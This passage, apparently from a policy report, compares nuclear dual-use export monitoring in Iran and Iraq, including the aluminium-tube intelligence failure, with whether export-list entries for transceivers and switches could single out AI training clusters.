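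Russia and China, two major suppliers, regard the UN ban as void. Both still belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and have their own export laws, so exporting a converter to Iran from either country still requires a license. However, no UN investigator will check whether anyone applied for one.

### Purchases since the June 2025 strikes

The bombing in June 2025 destroyed workshops as well as centrifuges. Five months later Iran did not appear able to make centrifuges in significant numbers, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Satellite images from January 2026 show a new roof on a building near Isfahan, in an area the Israeli military had linked to centrifuge manufacturing. The neighboring building was still in ruins, according to the institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026).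 American and Israeli strikes began a second war on February 28, 2026, and the full damage is unclear.

Most of the purchases made public since June 2025 are for missiles and aircraft. Bell and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that shipments from China carrying 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid missile fuel, began reaching Iran on September 29, 2025, two days after the sanctions returned. The chemical is not on the UN lists, and some of the ships had switched off their tracking systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. European intelligence sources supplied the information, so once again someone already watching Iran noticed the cargo without the help of a list entry.

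Machine tools deserve more attention from anyone worried about centrifuges, because the same lathe can often make parts for an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Iran Watch (2026) describes how an Iranian company, Control Afzar Tabriz, bought computer-controlled machines for the aircraft maker HESA from a manufacturer in Taiwan, using a Hong Kong company as an alternative recipient. In September 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and companies that it said had helped Iran obtain weapons and components, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan (Shalal, 2026).

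*Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Iranian trade that once passed through the United Arab Emirates will move to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. An American naval blockade was in force in November 2026, making overland and Caspian routes more attractive. Years of knowledge about Dubai trading companies will be less useful for monitoring Iran's imports.

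The strikes have made Iran's purchases more revealing in one respect. Iran lost its rotor workshops and must replace machines it had spent decades collecting, so orders for fiber-winding machines, rotor-forming machines and pressure gauges would again be meaningful. But nobody outside Iran knows how many rotors and bellows it made and stored after 2021. The IAEA has also been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent since the June strikes. Enriching such material to 90 percent takes only about a hundredth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A hidden plant to do this would be small, and Iran might be able to equip it with parts it already has.

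## Iraq: import monitoring and the aluminium tubes

Under the 2015 deal, exporting states could inspect the goods they sold to Iran, but they seem to have rarely used this right. In the 1990s, the UN Security Council imposed a much stricter system on Iraq, under which inspectors could look for imported goods anywhere in the country. It did so because Iraq had spent the 1980s buying goods for a nuclear weapons program, largely from European companies.

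### German engineers and European machine tools

Iraq began developing centrifuges in 1987, but progress was slow until German engineers brought European design data to Baghdad in August 1988. The Iraqis copied the documents immediately, according to *Nuclear*, a volume by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. More engineers followed with designs based on the technology of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Iraq then signed contracts with European firms for critical equipment and the technology to make key parts.

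The Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003) covers several of these firms, including H+H Metalform of Germany and the toolmakers Schaublin of Switzerland and Matrix Churchill of England. H+H Metalform made flow-forming machines, which squeeze a metal tube until it is longer and thinner. Iraqi buyers acquired Matrix Churchill in 1987. The British government licensed its exports although some officials knew that its machines were going to Iraqi arms factories. A prosecution of its executives collapsed in 1992 when the officials' knowledge came out in court.

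Iraq developed its first centrifuge design without foreign help. The machine had an aluminum rotor, vibrated badly, and never came close to its target speed. With German help, Iraq turned to maraging steel and made about 60 rotors, four of which passed inspection. It then smuggled in 30 finished carbon-fiber rotors, and by early 1991 it had one centrifuge running on a test stand. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to take safeguarded reactor fuel and enrich part of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges, to get enough uranium for one bomb.

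Foreign governments knew before 1991 that Iraq was working on centrifuges, but not how far the work had gone. The war with Iran gave Iraq an obvious non-nuclear reason to order machine tools, and the NSG had no dual-use list until 1992, when it adopted one in response to Iraq's program. Iraq's most valuable import was the centrifuge design, which the engineers brought with them. The *Case Study* (2005) of the Robb-Silberman commission, a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq, reports that in November 1990 American analysts judged Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program.

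Iraq's purchases also did not reveal where its centrifuge sites were. During the 1991 war, allied aircraft bombed nearly all of Iraq's main nuclear sites but missed the centrifuge research center at Rashdiya and the unfinished production plant at Al Furat, because nobody had found them.

### A notice from each end of the sale

After the war the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. In October 1991 the Council asked for a way to monitor what Iraq would buy once it was free to trade again. The UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995) sets out the plan. The Council approved it unanimously in resolution 1051 in March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import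 Monitoring Mechanism* (1996).

If an Iraqi fertilizer plant wanted a listed vacuum pump, Iraq would file a form at a monitoring center in Baghdad, naming the supplier, the item, the user and the expected shipping date. A joint unit of the Special Commission and the IAEA in New York would give the transaction a number, which Iraq would pass to the supplier. Before the pump shipped, the supplier's government would send the joint unit a separate form with the same number. When the pump arrived, inspectors could tag it, enter it in the plant's file and return later to check that it was still there. Iraq also had to keep the contract, shipping papers and letter of credit for inspectors to read.

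The system's strength was that Iraq and the supplier's government, which had different interests, both reported the same sale to one office. Nobody in New York had to approve the sale. If the supplier's government reported a pump and Iraq did not, Iraq had a discrepancy to explain. A buyer would have gained nothing by splitting an order among ten countries, because all ten notices would have reached the same office. The joint unit could also compare the total with what Iraqi industry plausibly needed. If the total was too high, the unit would tell Iraq to stop buying and then advise every government to sign no new contracts for the item.

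Smuggled goods would have no notices. Inspectors could search border posts and any other place in Iraq without warning. If they found an unreported listed item, there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and Iraq would have to give it up. Transit countries had to notify the joint unit if they learned that goods were really going to Iraq, but this rule did not help when middlemen hid the destination from them.

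The drafters considered unrestricted inspection essential and noted that no other trade control had it. The system also needed governments to make their companies report, and Iraq to file honestly or at least fear being caught. Even as written, the two sides' reporting duties differed. Iraq had to report everything in the monitoring plans, including items described only in general terms, whereas supplier governments had to report only items that the plans identified specifically. An AI agreement could copy the paired notices from importer and supplier fairly easily. The right to search a whole country without warning would be much harder to obtain, and Iraq conceded it only after losing a war.

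According to a United Nations record, a speaker at the Council meeting that adopted the resolution said the system would serve Iraq's interests by encouraging companies to trade with it. That trade never resumed on the scale the plan assumed. Sanctions stayed in force, and a sanctions committee still decided on each request for listed goods. Iraq was also refusing inspectors access to sites, which the Council deplored in resolution 1060 later in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Inspections ended in 1998. Notices could still reach New York after that, but nobody could check a tagged pump or search for an unreported one.

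It is unknown whether the system would have found a hidden centrifuge program. It operated with inspectors in the country for less than three years, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, so there was none to find.

### The order for 60,000 tubes

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a New York Times investigation. Some later requests were for more than 100,000. The tubes were to be made of 7075-T6, a heat-treated alloy, and to measure 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. In June 2001 foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000, and American analysts obtained samples.

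The tubes were on the NSG's dual-use list, which covers aluminum tubes with a strength of at least 460 megapascals and an outside diameter of more than 75 mm. They were 81 mm in diameter and made of 7075-T6 alloy, which reaches about 570 megapascals. The UN's monitoring plan for Iraq also listed such tubes, as possible centrifuge rotors.

In April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had little use outside uranium enrichment. The agency pointed to the alloy and to similarities with two early centrifuge designs, one by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe and one by the American physicist Jesse Beams. It also noted that Iraq had demanded very precise dimensions, had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube and was buying through middlemen in other countries. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, added that the tubes would make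 poor rocket bodies. This made the CIA's analysts more confident, because rockets were the main alternative use.

These arguments went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. Most of the agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and thought it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009.

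### What the Energy Department saw

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, disagreed the day after the CIA's first assessment. Its analysts accepted that a workshop could turn the tubes into rotors but thought Iraq more likely wanted them for conventional weapons. By May they had matched the tubes to those used in the Nasser 81, an 81 mm rocket that Iraq made and whose tubes it had declared to inspectors in 1996.

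| | Tubes ordered from 2001 | Iraqi rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Condition in the dual-use entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | Another aluminum alloy | 460 megapascals or more |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | More than 75 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | None |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | None |
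| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | None |

The tubes' thick walls were a serious drawback for a centrifuge. In the formula for a rotor's top speed, only the strength and density of the material matter. A thicker wall is stronger but also has more mass to hold together, and the two effects cancel. The extra metal would have added no speed, and the bearings would have had to carry a rotor about three times as heavy.

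The tubes' narrow diameter was the other drawback. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but that Iraq's pre-1991 carbon-fiber prototype had four to five times the capacity of a centrifuge made from them. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminum-tube centrifuges to make one weapon's worth of uranium a year. By Whitaker's rule of thumb, each would have contributed at most half a separative work unit a year, a tenth of the lowest figure in his range. An engineer who had already run the better machine would have had little reason to choose this one. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that the old aluminum designs were the only ones it had managed to build without much foreign help.

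The CIA had contractors spin the tubes. The first reported success was at 60,000 revolutions a minute, a surface speed of about 250 meters per second, well short of the 350 that an aluminum rotor can reach. In later tests, one sample ran for 65 minutes at 90,000 revolutions a minute, or about 380 meters per second, without visible damage, while three others deformed at slightly higher speeds. The Energy Department objected that a rotor has to run for years and needs a margin of about 20 percent. A former senior official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline," and the two agencies drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

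Other details fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Iraq wanted the tubes anodized (coated with a protective oxide layer), which a centrifuge does not need. The tolerances it requested were tight, but looser than those in its earlier centrifuge drawings. The price was not high, since an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances.

The strongest objection was that Iraq was not buying the other parts a centrifuge needs. Every rotor requires two end caps, an upper and a lower bearing, a casing and a motor. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the Energy Department argued that a real centrifuge order on this scale would have involved hundreds of thousands of other specific components, and that there was no sign of any. The Libyan cargo, by contrast, had held equal numbers of casings, pumps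 and crash rings.

The October 2002 estimate cited attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. All of these have non-nuclear uses, and the reporting on the magnets linked them to Iraq's missile program. The estimate also mistakenly stated that many staff of the planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges. They had worked on electromagnetic separation, which is why they knew about magnets.

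The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. It was the only agency that also rejected the larger conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because it did not think the evidence added up to a coherent weapons program. The Energy Department accepted that conclusion, relying on the magnets, the activities of Iraq's nuclear scientists and a report, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The commission called this position flawed. An Energy Department analyst admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

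### Why a rocket needed such exact tubes

The one real weakness in the rocket explanation was that Iraq's specifications seemed too strict for a cheap weapon fired in large salvos. Former Iraqi officials later gave the Iraq Survey Group a mundane account of the reason. The Nasser 81 was a copy of the Medusa, an Italian aircraft rocket, but Iraq fired it from the ground, and its shots scattered badly. In 2000 a committee of 17 set out to fix this without redesigning the rocket. Among other changes, it cut the permitted variation in the weight of the rocket bodies from 150 grams to 30 and tightened the diameter tolerances to match.

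The lead production engineer then asked suppliers for a wall-thickness tolerance twice as tight as the rocket reportedly needed, so that the tubes would still pass military inspection after machining. Iraq wanted the tubes coated because uncoated German tubes had corroded after being left outdoors, which angered the head of the military industries when he saw them.

An outsider could have guessed some of this. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, engineers outside the CIA argued that inexperienced designers copying a foreign rocket would ask for better tubes than they needed. The dimensions of the Medusa would also have helped. When a CIA officer suggested getting them, the agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The Army center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although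 the Energy Department had published them within the government a year earlier.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002 and examined the factory. They saw workers making rockets from the old tubes and counted about 13,000 finished ones. They also matched the ministry's approvals for tighter tolerances with the purchase requests that followed. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The CIA had already dismissed the rockets as a probable cover story, and the invasion began later that month.

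### Three verdicts

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets, and that the intelligence did not support the broader judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that administration officials played down the Energy and State departments' dissents when they spoke about the tubes in public.

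The Iraq Survey Group judged that the 81 mm rocket "best explained" the tubes, but it noted some unresolved questions. Iraq had earlier built the rocket with less precise tubes, and just before the war it was accepting inferior ones from its own factories while still trying to import better ones. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic momentum. Many of their witnesses had good reason to deny a nuclear purpose, and some contradicted one another. The 1996 declaration is better evidence than their testimony, because Iraq had described tubes of the same alloy and size to inspectors five years before anybody accused it of wanting them for centrifuges.

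In 2005 the commission called the misreading of the tubes the main cause of the error about Iraq's nuclear program. It traced the mistake to 1991, when analysts were surprised to learn that they had underestimated Iraq. Determined not to do so again, they came to treat evidence against a nuclear program as a sign of successful deception. When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, some analysts took even that as support for their own view, so no answer from Iraq could have changed their minds.

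The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argues that officials presented the evidence selectively because they needed support for a war, and reports that several government analysts felt pressured to keep quiet in public. Both accounts can be right, because officials could have presented the evidence selectively even if political pressure had not changed the analysts' conclusions.

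### On the list and still ambiguous

The tubes met both conditions on the dual-use list, so a government would have been right to refuse to license them for Iraq. The mistake was to treat the tubes' suitability for centrifuges as evidence of how Iraq was using them. All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, and the commission found that this agreement led many analysts to believe that Iraq was doing so.

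The aluminum entry could not separate the two uses, because a rocket body and a rotor both need a strong, light tube. Its 75 mm size limit also covers some rockets and not others. The American Mark 66 uses the same alloy but is only 70 mm across, so its tube would not be listed. Iraq's tubes were listed because the Medusa is a wider rocket. The wall thickness, the coating and the match with a weapon Iraq already made did favor one use over the other, but the entry covers none of them.

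Iraq's secrecy was just as ambiguous. Sanctions banned both the listed tubes and military imports in general, so Iraq had to hide the purchase whatever the tubes' intended use. It even used front companies to buy everyday goods that it could have bought openly. Resolution 1051's presumption about unreported goods would have been a sensible reason to confiscate the tubes, but it gave little reason to believe that a centrifuge plant existed.

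## Whether a list entry could single out AI network gear

An entry for AI network gear would affect far more ordinary buyers than the aluminum entry that covered Iraq's rocket tubes, so its conditions would have to separate AI clusters from other users of the same equipment. Drafting an entry in the NSG's style shows how far this is possible.

### Drafting the entry

A transceiver's data sheet gives three useful figures. The data rate is how much data the module carries each way, in gigabits per second (Gb/s). The module splits this among parallel streams called lanes, so an 800 Gb/s module may have eight lanes of 100 Gb/s or four of 200. The reach is the length of fiber it can drive, from under 100 meters inside a data center to 80 kilometers or more between cities.

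The figures for a switch are total bandwidth, port speed and radix (the number of ports). The largest switch chips of 2022 handled 51.2 terabits per second, which an operator could divide into 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second or 128 ports of 400.

| Candidate condition | Ordinary users it also covers | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Transceiver: 800 Gb/s or more | Cloud data centers, telephone links between cities, large laboratories | Two 400 Gb/s modules |
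| Transceiver: 200 Gb/s or more per lane | Long-distance telephone links | An 800 Gb/s module with 100 Gb/s lanes |
| Transceiver: reach of 2 km or less | Every cloud data center and scientific supercomputer | A 10 km module on a short link |
| Switch: total bandwidth of 51.2 Tb/s or more | Cloud data centers, big telephone routers, supercomputers | More switches of a smaller size |
| Switch: ports of 800 Gb/s or more | Cloud data centers, newer supercomputers | Ports of 400 Gb/s |
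| Switch: 128 ports or more | Cloud data centers, office buildings | An extra layer of switches |

The lane test gives the oddest results. Long-distance modules use a more elaborate light signal that puts 400 Gb/s or more on a single wavelength. The test would cover telephone equipment from several years ago but miss an AI cluster's 800 Gb/s module that used eight slower lanes. Limiting the entry to short reaches would exempt the telephone companies, but a buyer could then use long-reach modules on short links, which cost more but work well there.

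Radix has the best claim to a physical basis, because it sets how many machines a network can join before it needs another layer of switches. In a standard two-layer design where all the machines can send at full speed at once, switches with $k$ ports connect at most

$$N = \frac{k^2}{2}$$

machines. That is 2,048 machines with 64-port switches and 8,192 with 128-port ones. A third layer raises the maximum to $k^3/4$. Cloud companies want a high radix for the same reason as AI companies, however, and on its own the test would also cover the switch in an office building that has hundreds of slow ports for desks and telephones.

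An entry that required a switch to meet all the conditions at once would exclude the office building and the older supercomputers, but it would still cover the cloud company, whose newest switches meet every condition. Whether a switch meets the conditions also depends on its settings, since an operator can run the same box as 64 fast ports or 128 slower ones. The NSG already has this difficulty with software-locked converters.

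A list entry based on what a switch does might single out AI gear better than one based on speed. Some switches can add up numbers from many chips as the data passes through, and AI training needs such sums constantly. But scientific supercomputers also use this feature, and chips can do the adding themselves if the switch cannot.

American chip rules suggest another approach, based partly on a product's intended market. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's export licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exempts chips below a performance limit if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". That wording separates gaming chips from AI chips fairly well, but it would not single out AI gear among the fastest switches, since data centers are their main market. If the wording were narrowed to gear marketed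 for AI, manufacturers could avoid the rule by changing their marketing.

### Why 600 Hz lasts and 800 Gb/s does not

A centrifuge needs a certain wall speed because of the weights of two uranium isotopes, which never change. Training has no such minimum. Suppose that in each step the chips spend a time $T$ computing and a time $C$ exchanging results. Halving the speed of the network lengthens the step by a factor of

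$$\frac{T + 2C}{T + C}$$

If exchanging data takes a tenth as long as computing, doubling the exchange time makes the run 9 percent longer. If it takes half as long, doubling it makes the run a third longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by overlapping the two. By contrast, a builder of narrow centrifuges who stayed just below 600 Hz needed three to eight times as many machines.

The network speeds that AI companies buy rise quickly. The table shows the network connection per chip in successive systems from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

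| Nvidia system | Year | Network speed per chip | Compared with an 800 Gb/s threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 200 Gb/s | A quarter |
| H100 | 2022 | 400 Gb/s | Half |
| GB300 | 2025 | 800 Gb/s | Equal |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 1,600 Gb/s | Double |

That is a doubling about every two years. Switch capacity has grown almost as fast. The largest chips from Broadcom, a major supplier, went from 12.8 Tb/s in 2017 to 102.4 Tb/s in 2025. In August 2026, transceiver manufacturers were racing to move from 800 Gb/s modules to 1,600 Gb/s ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*.

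An 800 Gb/s threshold written in 2022 would have singled out the most advanced equipment. By 2025, 800 Gb/s was the normal connection speed for a new AI chip, and by 2026 it was half the speed of the newest connection. General cloud networks tend to run about a generation behind AI clusters, so at this pace 800 Gb/s would be routine there by about 2028.

Raising the threshold every two years would spare the cloud companies, but each increase would release equipment that had already proved sufficient for training large models. That equipment doesn't become less useful for training when something faster comes out. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, one of the biggest models of 2024, on about 16,000 H100 chips with 400 Gb/s connections. An entry that started at 800 Gb/s would have missed that network when it was new. The NSG did not face this tradeoff with its 600 Hz floor.

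American regulators have already had to revise one network threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and connected at more than 100 Gb/s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which raised the network figure to 300 Gb/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out. The department expected to keep updating the figures as technology advanced, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

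Neither network figure narrowed that definition much. Reaching 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips at the usual 16-bit precision, and nobody would connect that many at less than 300 Gb/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became final. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still counts it as evidence that governments can run this kind of reporting, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

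A speed threshold that nobody raises eventually covers almost everything. In August 2026, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official online text of the American list, still had an entry, 5A991, for transmission equipment faster than 45 megabits per second and switches with ports above 33 megabits per second. An 800 Gb/s module runs at nearly 18,000 times the first limit, and a great deal of household equipment exceeds it too. The entry does little harm because the equipment is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which mainly affects a few heavily restricted countries, but it covers too much to single out AI network gear.

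The computer entry on the same list has needed repeated updates. Its performance limit, measured in weighted teraflops, rose from 0.75 in the mid-2000s to 29 by the time companies commented on the October 2022 chip rules, and is now 70. Revisions announced in advance can also give buyers time to stockpile. BIS defended the short notice it gave in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. A network threshold that tightened every few years would create that opportunity each time a change was announced in advance.

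### Ways around the entry

Suppose a buyer wants to connect 8,192 AI chips, each with one 400 Gb/s port. With 128-port switches, the network needs two layers, 192 switches and 16,384 links, which take 32,768 transceivers if they are all fiber. If the list entry covers those switches, the buyer can avoid it by using 32-port ones, which handle 12.8 Tb/s, as the best switches did in 2017. The network then needs three layers, 1,280 switches and 49,152 transceivers.

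The buyer needs more money, space and electricity but ends up with the same connections, and the chips still cost far more than the network. Two 400 Gb/s transceivers can likewise replace one 800 Gb/s transceiver if there are enough ports. The scroll-pump entry has the same weakness. This kind of evasion makes the order much larger, which helps an analyst only if someone is adding up purchases of unlisted goods.

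Using copper cable is a second way to avoid a list entry. Tom's Hardware reports that copper still dominates the connections between processors, although ordinary copper cable becomes impractical beyond a meter or two as lanes approach 200 Gb/s. That distance is enough to connect a chip to a switch in the same rack. If the builder in the example puts the first layer of switches beside the chips and connects them with copper, the two-layer network needs only half of its 32,768 transceivers.

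Copper links inside a modern rack carry much more traffic than the fiber links outside it. Nvidia's GB200 rack connects 72 chips over copper at 7.2 Tb/s each way per chip, 18 times the 400 Gb/s that each chip typically has to the rest of the cluster. These connections come with the rack, so no separate order for network gear would reveal them. When Iran switched from maraging steel to carbon fiber for its centrifuges, it still needed a listed material, but moving traffic from fiber to copper replaces network gear with short cables that no government is likely to license.

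The third change is that manufacturers are building optics into the switch, next to its main chip, so that the signal travels a shorter distance as electricity. They are doing this for engineering reasons, whether or not anyone wants to hide a cluster. The fiber plugs straight into the switch, so there is no separate module to buy. With copper inside the racks and built-in optics between the switches, the example cluster needs no plug-in transceivers. Tom's Hardware expects the optics to move next to the AI chips eventually.

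The NSG's test of whether a buyer could remove the listed part would not help here, because nobody needs to take the optics out of a switch. A transceiver entry would therefore have less and less to cover over time. A switch entry would become somewhat more useful, since one expensive box would contain parts that used to come from several suppliers.

Changing the training method does the most damage to a list entry, because it leaves no purchase behind. Under methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of chips train separately for many steps before they merge what they have learned, instead of exchanging results at every step. If a model has $P$ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) of $b$ bytes each, a step takes $t$ seconds, and the groups merge every $H$ steps, each group must send on average roughly

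$$B = \frac{8\,b\,P}{H\,t}$$

bits per second to the others. For a trillion parameters of 2 bytes and steps of 10 seconds, merging at every step takes 1,600 Gb/s. Merging every hundred steps takes 16 Gb/s, which an ordinary leased line can carry. The price is that the groups drift apart between merges, so the training may need more computing to reach the same quality. The chips within each group still need fast links, but the groups can be small and far apart.

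*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. This is one reason the study favors tracking chips over searching for hidden data centers. The closest equivalent for a centrifuge builder is to use a wide rotor, which can run on an unlisted drive. But unlike an AI company, which only has to change its software, the builder still has to make the rotor, and the list covers the carbon-fiber tubes and winding machines.

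According to the same study, limiting network speed could still be useful at sites that inspectors already know. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict the group's outside connection to a speed sufficient for a chatbot's text and far too slow for training results. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. They would need physical access to the machines, though, which they lack at a hidden cluster. They would also have to lower the limit as methods for training over slow links improved.

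### The entry that already exists

One entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list comes close to describing an AI network. Wassenaar is a group of exporting states that does for conventional arms and general high technology what the NSG does for nuclear goods. The American version of the entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment "specially designed" to aggregate the performance of computers through external connections faster than 2.0 gigabytes per second (16 Gb/s) per link, which is one-fiftieth the speed of an 800 Gb/s port.

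Entry 4A003.g would cover nearly every switch in a modern data center if speed were its only test, but three things prevent this. First, the entry covers only equipment specially designed to combine computers, a design test like the one in the NSG's trigger list, and an exporter can reasonably argue that a switch suited to any data center does not meet it. Second, a note exempts internal connections, passive equipment such as plain cables, and two broad classes of network controller. Third, when an exporter asked how the 2022 chip controls applied to network equipment, BIS replied that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer product, and 4A003.g is in the computer category.

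The entry was still in force in August 2026. The eCFR lists it under one of the less strict national-security controls, and a standing exception lets exporters ship to most countries, but not China, without a license. Equipment that also contains AI chips above the chip limits falls under the much stricter chip rules, so its connections are controlled along with the chips.

The rules for measuring a computer's performance have a similar gap. An exporter adds up the processors that share memory but leaves out any combination joined by a local network or by software-managed connections. A cluster of thousands of servers on an ordinary network therefore counts as thousands of separate computers. The method also excludes calculations at less than 64-bit precision, which AI training relies on. The rule made sense for scientific computing in weapons design, which the drafters had in mind.

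The United States restricts network gear for large Chinese computers based on its use. Exporters need a license for many otherwise unrestricted goods if they know the goods are for building or running a "supercomputer" in China, which the rules define by performance and physical volume. One company asked whether this covers equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network. BIS answered that it does not if the equipment plays no part in making or running the supercomputer, but that the exporter would have to look into the connection.

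This works like the nuclear catch-all control and also depends on what the seller knows. Another commenter described the difficulty of a "moving target". A Chinese computing center could be under the limit when it signed a statement of use, and its operator could later exceed the limit by adding parts from other suppliers. A switch entry based on the size of the buyer's cluster would have the same problem, since a network can grow for years through unremarkable orders.

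### The limit on chip-to-chip speed

The United States has also tried to control AI directly through connection speed. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that had both a minimum computing performance and a total data rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Chips below either limit could still be exported.

Nvidia responded quickly and legally by reducing the connection speed and leaving the computing performance unchanged. The A800, its version of the A100 for China, had 400 gigabytes per second where the original had 600, and the H800 had 400 where the H100 had 900. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that the government then dropped the parameter Nvidia had designed these chips around.

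The department explained in BIS (2023), a summary of the October 2023 rule, that it had considered public comments, recent technology and the first rule's effect on national security. According to the rule itself, some chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes the change as replacing connection speed with "performance density", which is computing performance divided by chip area.

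Under the new rule, a data-center chip needed a license for China if its performance score reached 4,800, or if it reached only 1,600 but packed that performance into a small enough area. The second test, for density, was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with three smaller ones that added up to the same score. Dividing a chip leaves its density unchanged, so the smaller chips stay on the list. For less powerful data-center chips, the exporter could notify the department and wait 25 days for an objection. A government that wanted to record sales of network equipment without banning them could use the same procedure.

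An entry for AI network gear could not use density as easily. The nearest equivalent for a transceiver is the rate per lane, and a builder who falls back on older, slower lanes loses little beyond space and electricity. The H800, a chip with a slower connection, gives some idea of how well engineers can work within such a limit. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, then among the strongest available, on 2,048 H800s. The slower connection did not stop its engineers, though they put a lot of effort into reducing communication.

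Connection speed returned as a licensing criterion in April 2025, when Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit the 2023 rule. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government agreed that summer to license the H20. The April condition was easier to apply than one for switches would be, because the H20 was already an AI chip and officials only had to decide how good a chip China could have.

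## Ordinary buyers and the odds of a false alarm

A list entry that covers every cloud company could still help if analysts could tell suspicious orders from routine ones. But when the base rate is low, with very few hidden facilities among many innocent buyers, most alarms are false, and Bayes' rule gives the exact odds.

In words, the chance that an alarm is genuine is the number of genuine alarms divided by the number of all alarms. In symbols, let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the chance that a hidden facility's order sets off an alarm, and $f$ the chance that an innocent order does. Then

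$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

If $b$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate $f$ matters far more than the detection rate $d$. Raising $d$ from 90 to 100 percent increases the probability that an alarm is correct only slightly, while halving $f$ nearly doubles it.

The table below applies the rule to two imaginary items. All the inputs are assumptions: one hidden facility buys each item, the alarm detects that facility 90 percent of the time, and 1 percent of innocent buyers also set off the alarm.

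| | Specialized part | Common part |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent buyers (assumed) | 20 | 5,000 |
| Expected genuine alarms | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.2 | 50 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 82 percent | 1.8 percent |

The alarm about the common part is still useful because it cuts the list of suspects from 5,001 to about 51. Whether that is enough depends on the next step. An office could make 51 phone calls in a week, but no government would accept 51 surprise inspections to find one site. With 5,000 innocent buyers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018 percent, or one innocent buyer in 5,600, for a flagged buyer to have even odds of being the right one.

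The example also assumes that somebody is cheating. If analysts put the chance of that at only one in ten, an alarm about the specialized part would be genuine about 31 percent of the time, and an alarm about the common part less than 0.2 percent of the time. The odds depend heavily on the starting estimate, and the American analysts who misread Iraq's aluminum tubes had started from a high one.

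### The converters behind one bomb a year

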